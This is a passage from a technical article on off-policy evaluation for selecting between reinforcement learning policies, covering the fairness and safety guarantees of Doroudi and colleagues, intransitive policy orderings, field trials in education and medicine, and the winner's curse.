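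With 300 sessions of five steps and the 99% candidates, the smallest $\varepsilon$ that passes at $\delta=0.5$ is 10.3. Since no gap can exceed 5, the school should expect Algorithm 1 to refuse. If the candidates took their preferred actions only 60% of the time, $B$ would fall from 304 to about 25, and any $\varepsilon$ of 0.85 or more would pass. The algorithm would also refuse in the ten-state chain and the two-chain task, where importance sampling favoured the worse policy.

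The published versions disagree about when Algorithm 1 is fair. The UAI text by Doroudi and colleagues requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least the gap and $\delta$ to be at least 0.5, while the abridgement and the extended abstract print "at most" in both places. The proof shows that "at most" is right. Passing the check means that $2n/B^2\ge\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, and putting this into the bound on a wrong choice gives

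$$\Pr(\text{wrong choice})\le\delta^{(\Delta/\varepsilon)^2}$$

If $\varepsilon\le\Delta$, the exponent is at least 1, so the error is at most $\delta$, and the choice is fair when $\delta\le0.5$. If $\varepsilon$ is twice the gap, the bound at $\delta=0.5$ rises to 0.84, which is too high to guarantee a fair choice. In the one-step example, setting $\varepsilon=0.81$, the exact gap, and $\delta=0.99$ meets both conditions in the UAI wording, yet the check passes with a single logged step, where importance sampling is wrong 90% of the time.

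The UAI text and the abridgement make the same reversal when they recommend $\delta$ above 0.5 for a stronger guarantee. An analyst who wants the better policy 95% of the time should set $\delta=0.05$. This requires 4.3 times as much logged data as $\delta=0.5$, about the same increase as adding one step per trajectory.

In all three versions, the user can choose either an $\varepsilon$ believed to be at least the gap or one small enough that they would accept a policy worse by that amount. The first option again reverses the inequality, since $\varepsilon$ should be at most the gap. The second works, and the school doesn't need to know the gap to use it. If the gap is at least $\varepsilon$, the guarantee holds. If the gap is smaller, the algorithm may choose the wrong policy more than half the time, but that policy is worse by less than $\varepsilon$. The school should therefore set $\varepsilon$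 to the smallest difference in learning that would matter to it. This is close to the standard that Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues use, under which a method must return a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Estimating $\varepsilon$ from the same log would defeat the purpose. In the one-step example, a log consisting of a single a2 gives an estimated gap of 9, although the true gap is 0.81.

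Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill compare this procedure to a power analysis, in which a researcher assumes an effect size and calculates how many participants a trial needs to detect it. They say the goals differ, because hypothesis testing usually aims to make errors rare, while fairness only requires that the better policy be chosen at least as often as the worse one. A researcher can also recruit more participants, but the school already has its log, so it will usually want to fix $n$ and solve for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that passes. If that $\varepsilon$ is larger than any plausible gap, the school can't use the log to justify a choice by this test, and a trial may be the better option.

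Algorithm 3 extends the method to $k$ policies through pairwise comparisons, and it names a policy only if that policy beats all the others. It needs at most $2k-3$ comparisons and divides the allowed error among them. With ten candidates of similar range, this requires about five times as much data as with two. (The algorithm as printed divides by $2k+3$ instead, which is slightly more cautious than the proof requires.)

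### Safety without an assumed gap

Safety is a different guarantee that does not involve $\varepsilon$. A selection rule is safe with probability $1-\delta$ if it selects a worse policy with probability at most $\delta$, measured over all logs, including those for which it selects none. Doroudi and colleagues adapted the idea from earlier work on learning new policies. The method in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, lets the user set a minimum performance and returns a policy below it with probability at most $\delta$. In *Lecture 15* of her reinforcement learning course, Brunskill (2019) asks for a similar property, that an algorithm should rarely replace the current policy with a worse one.

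Algorithm 2 achieves safety with a margin around the estimated difference:

$$\beta=B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

It names $\pi_1$ if the IS estimate for $\pi_1$ exceeds that for $\pi_2$ by more than $\beta$, names $\pi_2$ in the opposite case, and otherwise returns "No Fair Comparison". By Hoeffding's inequality, the true difference lies within $\beta$ of the estimated one with probability at least $1-\delta$. Whenever it does, an estimated difference larger than $\beta$ has the right sign. This is Theorem 6.4. (The printed proof omits the factor $B$ from the margin, but the algorithm includes it.)

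Algorithm 2 resembles a hypothesis test, and unlike the check in Algorithm 1, its result depends on the logged rewards. It is also conservative. In the one-step example with $\delta=0.05$, the margin does not fall to the true gap of 0.81 until the log has about 340 steps, although the error of plain importance sampling is below 5% from 29 steps onward.

Without $\varepsilon$, safety does not guarantee that the algorithm is reliable when it does answer. A rule that picks the worse policy for 4% of logs, the better one for 1% and neither for the rest is safe at $\delta=0.05$, but four out of five of its recommendations are wrong. Doroudi and colleagues acknowledge this and call safety the weaker property, which is true for two policies at $\delta=0.5$. At $\delta=0.05$, however, neither property implies the other, since a coin toss is fair but not safe.

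Tighter bounds could make Algorithm 2 more useful. The capping method of Thomas and colleagues gives a lower bound for one candidate. Applying the same method to the amount by which each return falls short of the maximum would give an upper bound for the other, because the weights average 1. The school could then split the allowed error between the two bounds and choose the first candidate if its lower bound were higher than the second's upper bound.

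Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, derive newer bounds for one-step decisions by replacing each weighted reward with a logarithm that grows more slowly. They prove that their bound is tighter than several earlier ones. Their method selects the candidate with the best smoothed estimate, which favours candidates that the log covers well, but it always selects a policy and does not ensure fairness. In the one-step example, when the log contains only a1, the smoothed estimate is 0 for the candidate and positive for the behaviour policy, so the choice is wrong just as often as with plain importance sampling.

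### Choosing the likely winner of a trial

Since the policy with the lower value can have the higher average return even in a trial, Doroudi and colleagues ask whether value is the right standard when data are limited. A policy may have a high value only because of a rare, very large return that would not occur in most trials. They consider a second ordering, in which one policy is better than another if, when each is run $m$ times, its average return is at least as likely to be the higher of the two as the lower. This ordering suits someone who wants to beat a baseline in an experiment. The trial size $m$ need not match the size of the log, so a company with data from 1,000 users might set $m$ to a million if it expects that many users. When returns are symmetrically distributed, the two orderings agree.

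For small trials, the new ordering can favour very poor policies. In the example behind Theorem 6.6, one policy always earns 0.0002, while the other earns 0.0001 with probability 0.51 and 1 with probability 0.49. The first does better in 51% of single-run trials, so it ranks higher at $m=1$, even though the second has an expected value of about 0.49. With a suitable behaviour policy and $\delta=0.5$, Algorithm 2 returns the second policy 51% of the time. This makes the algorithm unsafe under the new ordering, although the second policy is the better choice by expected value.

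The ordering can also be circular. For single-run trials, the paper's construction reduces to three policies:

| Policy | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| π1 | 2 with probability 0.618, otherwise 0 | 1.24 |
| π2 | always 1 | 1 |
| π3 | 3 with probability 0.382, otherwise 0.5 | 1.45 |

π1 beats π2 whenever it earns 2, and π2 beats π3 whenever π3 earns 0.5, each with probability 0.618. π3 beats π1 if it earns 3, or if it earns 0.5 while π1 earns nothing. That probability is 0.382 + 0.618 × 0.382, which is again 0.618. Each policy therefore loses to one of the others, and there is no best policy to select. Similar cycles exist for every trial size, with larger and rarer rewards.

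The mathematician Stanisław Trybuła showed in 1965 that in any cycle of independent random quantities, whatever its length, at least one beats the next with probability below 0.75. A rule that picks a policy only when that policy's chance of winning the trial is at least 0.75 can therefore never make choices that form a cycle. Doroudi and colleagues call a fair rule transitively fair if it declines to choose between policies that belong to a cycle.

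Guaranteeing that importance sampling agrees with a trial takes more data than guaranteeing that it agrees with the true values. Theorem 6.3 adds 1 to each largest weight in $B$, because the proof has to allow for chance in the imagined trial as well as in the log. The theorem also requires the trial to separate the policies by at least $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the proof assumes this separation is in a fixed direction. It covers only trials whose size is a multiple of the log's. For $\varepsilon=1$ in the five-step task, with $\delta=0.25$ to rule out cycles, the number of logged trajectories required rises from 32,100 to about 54,300.

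Theorem 6.5 gives the safe version, but its printed condition requires an absolute difference to be at least zero, which is always true. The proof works if the allowed error is $\delta$ times the better policy's chance of winning the trial. Ignoring ties, that chance is at least one half, so an analyst who doesn't know it can run Algorithm 2 with the enlarged $B$ and half the intended $\delta$.

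## What to check before deploying the selected policy

Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill tested their methods only on small tasks they had constructed. Studies with real students, patients and customers include a few live trials of policies chosen offline. These studies have also exposed errors that arise when an analyst searches through many policies instead of comparing two.

### Offline choices tried on students

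Refraction is an online game in which children split laser beams to learn fractions. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (2014), Mandel, Liu, Brunskill and colleagues tried to order the game's concepts so that players would keep playing. For about six weeks, the game picked each next concept at random from those allowed, and 11,300 players reached the first of six such choices. The team used this log to compare more than twenty ways of constructing a policy.

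The team used per-decision importance sampling. The rules of the game allowed 560 sequences. If all were equally likely, only about 20 of the 11,300 players would have been on course for any given sequence in full, but many more would have matched its first two or three choices and so counted towards the estimate of its early rewards. The team rejected weighted importance sampling because of its bias. They also split the log into five consecutive periods, learned each policy on four and evaluated it on the fifth, so that a policy suited only to one period, such as a school holiday, would score badly.

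Players could quit at any time, so the policy affected the length of the trajectory. Mandel and colleagues gave one point for each concept completed after the first, and a player who quit earned no more points. The models behind the adaptive policies included a terminal state for players who had quit. With at most six choices, the weights also stayed far smaller than in the 80-step task where short trajectories made importance sampling misleading.

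The team then ran four policies with 500 players each. The adaptive policy with the best offline estimate earned 32% more reward than a random order or the designers' order, a gain of 0.38 concepts per player. The best fixed sequence did not differ significantly from random. All four averages fell within the 95% intervals from the offline analysis. The trial is good evidence that the selected policy beat the designers' one. But the team didn't run the twenty or so rejected policies, so the trial can't show whether importance sampling picked the best candidate. The reward measured persistence, which is only a rough proxy for learning.

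In other tutoring projects, policies selected by off-policy estimates have been ineffective, according to earlier work cited by Gao, Yang and Chi (2024) in *Get a Head Start*. One reason they give is that different groups of students can need different policies. Their method groups students by their first logged activity and selects a policy for each group. On a university probability tutor, it improved learning compared with a single policy that existing off-policy methods had selected for everyone. But grouping leaves less data for each selection. One group had only 45 students in the log, and Gao and colleagues added simulated trajectories, which can't supply information missing from those 45 records.

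If the log rarely matches a candidate policy, the school could simulate students instead. But evaluating a policy with the same student model that produced it can give too optimistic a result, because the policy may do well only through that model's mistakes. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, propose simulating each candidate under several student models. A candidate that beats the alternative under every model is worth trying with students, while one that wins only under the model it came from is suspect. In case studies of a fractions tutor and a concept-learning task, the matrix could be used to identify both a policy that might not help real students and one that might. The method does not protect against a mistake that all the models share.

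### One decision at a time

Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, avoided long products of ratios by treating every hint as a separate decision. When a student in one of six online science courses answered a question wrongly, the system chose at random among the hints and other aids for that question, usually about four. With four options, importance sampling evaluates a policy that always shows a particular hint using a single ratio per student, which is 4 for those who saw the hint and 0 for everyone else. WIS then reduces to the average outcome among students who saw the hint, as in a randomised trial. Evaluating a policy that covers whole sessions would mean multiplying the ratios, so a student with five wrong answers could have a weight of 4⁵, or 1,024.

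Choosing the best hint was difficult even with a million students. When hints were ranked by students' performance over the whole session, rankings from one part of the data often differed from rankings in another. In biology, the best and worst hints for a question differed on average by 0.30 on this measure, which had a variance of 3.6. With 100 students per hint, that gap is about 1.1 standard errors. The gap in success on a second attempt at the same question is about 3.5 standard errors. Schmucker and colleagues therefore selected a hint by a mixture of both outcomes only when a significance test supported that choice, and otherwise by second-attempt success alone.

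In 166,000 live sessions, the selected hints had better average results than random ones in all six courses. In biology, second-attempt success rose by 9.8 percentage points, against an offline estimate of 11.3. The share of sessions that students completed successfully rose by 3.6 points, against an estimate of 0.7. The two samples differed somewhat, but a likely reason the second estimate was too low is that each offline estimate changes one hint and leaves the student's other hints random, whereas students in the live test got selected hints throughout. Such an estimate could also be too high, for example if two hints teach the same thing.

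### Searching among many policies

Mandel and colleagues also searched all 560 fixed sequences for the one with the highest importance sampling estimate. On held-out players, that sequence did worse than one they extracted from their best adaptive policy. A search for high estimates finds policies whose value is overestimated as well as good ones.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) describes one way this happens. Suppose some patients arrive very ill and do badly under any treatment. A policy can't change who arrives, but it can give each of these patients a treatment other than the one in the log. Their weights are then all zero and their bad outcomes drop out of the estimate, so WIS averages over only the healthier patients.

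In Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill's example, the right action earns 1 in half of the cases, and every action earns either −1 or −5 in the other half, so the best possible policy has a value of 0. A search can reach an estimate of 1 by selecting a policy that avoids the logged actions in the second half, even though that policy may take actions there that earn −5.

Holding out part of the log for validation doesn't fix this, because the same kind of patient can drop out of the held-out estimate too. Suppose doctors give a treatment to one in 1,000 of the sickest patients and the candidate policy gives it to all of them. A held-out set with 500 of these patients contains no example of the treatment 61% of the time, and the WIS estimate then leaves out the whole group. Plain importance sampling has the same skew here as in the one-step example, because some held-out sets contain a patient with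 a weight of 1,000.

A hospital can also average the weights separately for its sickest patients, or a school for its weakest students. A policy can't affect anything that happened before its first action, so the expected weight is 1 within any group that shares a starting condition. If the average for such a group is near 0, the estimate provides almost no information about that group.

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is to restrict the search to eligible actions. In each state, the policy may take only actions that the log records for that state or for one within a chosen distance of it. As the log grows, every action that the behaviour policy might take becomes eligible. The authors compared this with an otherwise similar search without the restriction:

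| Measure | Eligible actions only | No restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour simulator: value when run | 95.9 ± 1.7 | 77.3 ± 14.6 |
| Tumour simulator: overestimate | −1.3 ± 1.9 | 15.7 ± 14.3 |
| Sepsis records: estimated value | 92.3 | 86.9 |
| Sepsis records: effective sample size | 437 | 289 |

The simulator models chemotherapy for brain tumours over 30 months. A value of 0 corresponds to random treatment and 100 to the best policy found by training directly in the simulator. The ± figures are standard errors over five runs. The difference in value is only about 1.3 standard errors, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. The difference in reliability is clearer, since the standard deviation between runs was about 33 without the restriction and 4 with it. A method that assumes the recorded state contains everything relevant scored 100.0 in a version of the simulator where this was true,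 against 89.5 for eligible actions. It scored only 19.6 in the original version.

The sepsis result is weaker evidence because no one treated patients with either policy. The value of 92.3 is a weighted importance sampling estimate with capped weights, and it relies on estimates of the doctors' treatment probabilities. Estimating these probabilities with a neural network instead lowered the value for eligible actions to 86.4, a drop slightly larger than the original advantage over unrestricted search. The higher effective sample size, out of 2,995 test patients, is reassuring, but it can't confirm that the policy would help patients.

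### The winner's curse

The winner's curse is the tendency of a selected policy's estimate to be too high, because selection favours policies whose values were overestimated by chance. This is a different problem from choosing the wrong policy, and either can occur without the other. Suppose a school compares ten equally good teaching rules using independent, unbiased estimates with normally distributed errors. The school cannot choose wrongly, but the highest estimate will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. In the two-chain task, importance sampling typically chose the worse policy while underestimating its value.

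Testing the selected policy on new data gives an estimate that the selection did not inflate. Mandel and colleagues compared five versions of their adaptive policy and deployed the one with the largest advantage over random on its held-out period, so its offline score was probably too high. But they measured their 32% gain on new players, so the selection could not have inflated it.

Many published gains lack this protection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) surveyed 55 *Management Science* papers that reported improvements from data-driven policies. Of these, 53 relied on a fitted model to predict what would have happened under the new policy, and 35 used exactly the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it.

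Fitting a second model to separate data does not solve the problem if both models make the same mistake. In one of the paper's examples, an outcome improves steadily with the dose up to 99% of the maximum, then falls to zero at the maximum. A straight line through the origin fits almost all of the data well. Its prediction is highest at the maximum dose, where it predicts 99.5% of the best possible outcome, but the true outcome is zero. A second sample would produce practically the same line.

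Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 places in the United States. They made employment depend on the person and on the place but not on the combination, so with every place full, no reassignment could raise the expected employment rate. Model-based evaluation still gave estimated gains of around 60%, similar to the 22–75% that researchers had reported for real refugee data. The simulation doesn't prove that the reported gains were false. In 2026, after Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the original teams produced new estimates without relying on a predictive model, and Bastani and colleagues accept that these establish gains.

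Bastani and colleagues recommend importance weighting on held-out data from a randomised experiment, optionally with a doubly robust correction, to get a confidence interval for how much one finished policy improves on the current one. This is mostly consistent with the 2017 warning from Doroudi and colleagues against ranking policies by their estimates alone. If the interval is wide and includes zero, the school can't yet claim a gain, whereas ranking by the estimates alone would still put one policy first.

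If the school evaluates five candidates on the held-out data and keeps the best, the winner's curse returns, so the school needs fresh data for the final estimate. The usual confidence interval assumes that the average weighted return roughly follows a bell curve. This assumption is reasonable for single decisions with enough data, but not for long trajectories like those in the ten-state chain. Even for single decisions, the method can need a lot of data. With 43 equally large places, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would happen to have gone to the place a new policy would choose.

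### From an offline choice to a live trial

One response is to look for policies whose gains can be verified with the available data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, use training data to predict a policy's gain over the existing one and the ratio of that gain to its standard error in a later importance-weighted test on held-out data. This ratio determines how likely the gain is to be statistically significant in that test. They then find the policies for which neither the gain nor the ratio can be increased without reducing the other, and the decision-maker picks one.

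The policy that is easiest to verify stays close to the behaviour policy. It changes treatment probabilities most for people whose predicted outcomes differ greatly between treatments and vary little within each treatment. The policy with the largest predicted gain can be much harder to verify. The school therefore has a reason to try a moderate version of a new rule first. The gain would probably be smaller, but if the moderate version still randomises, its log will cover the bolder version better.

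A school could also use the log only to decide which cases need a trial. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Meta, proposes such a rule for ranking advertisements. For each candidate policy, the team estimates the share of its choices that the log hardly covers. In large samples, and if the team's models are accurate for the other choices, trusting the offline choice loses at most twice the largest such share multiplied by the maximum reward. If this is more than the company is willing to lose, it runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to the candidates.

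The rule is very conservative. In the team's simulations, the poorly covered share averaged about 12% even where overlap was good, so the possible loss in click probability was at least 0.24. The average loss, however, was below 0.005 for every method they tried. With any sensible tolerance, the rule would require a trial in all these cases. The team has not yet tested the rule in live operation.

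Malmir and colleagues' production data are more informative because five candidates had already served live traffic, so their actual click rates were known. Importance sampling, with estimated and capped weights, picked the best candidate in 24% of 50 random subsamples, compared with 20% expected from a random pick. Its value estimates were off by only 4.1% on average. A reward model trained to suit the candidates' choices was off by 11.6%, yet it picked the best candidate 40% of the time. The top two candidates were nearly tied under this model, and their order reversed in 24 of the 50 subsamples. The team concluded that these candidates should go to an A/B test.

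The school can run the same check by repeatedly drawing part of its log and seeing whether the preferred policy changes. If it often changes, the choice is too close to make offline. A stable preference is weaker evidence, because resampling can't add trajectories that the log lacks. In the one-step example, a log that contains only a1 gives the same wrong answer in every subsample.
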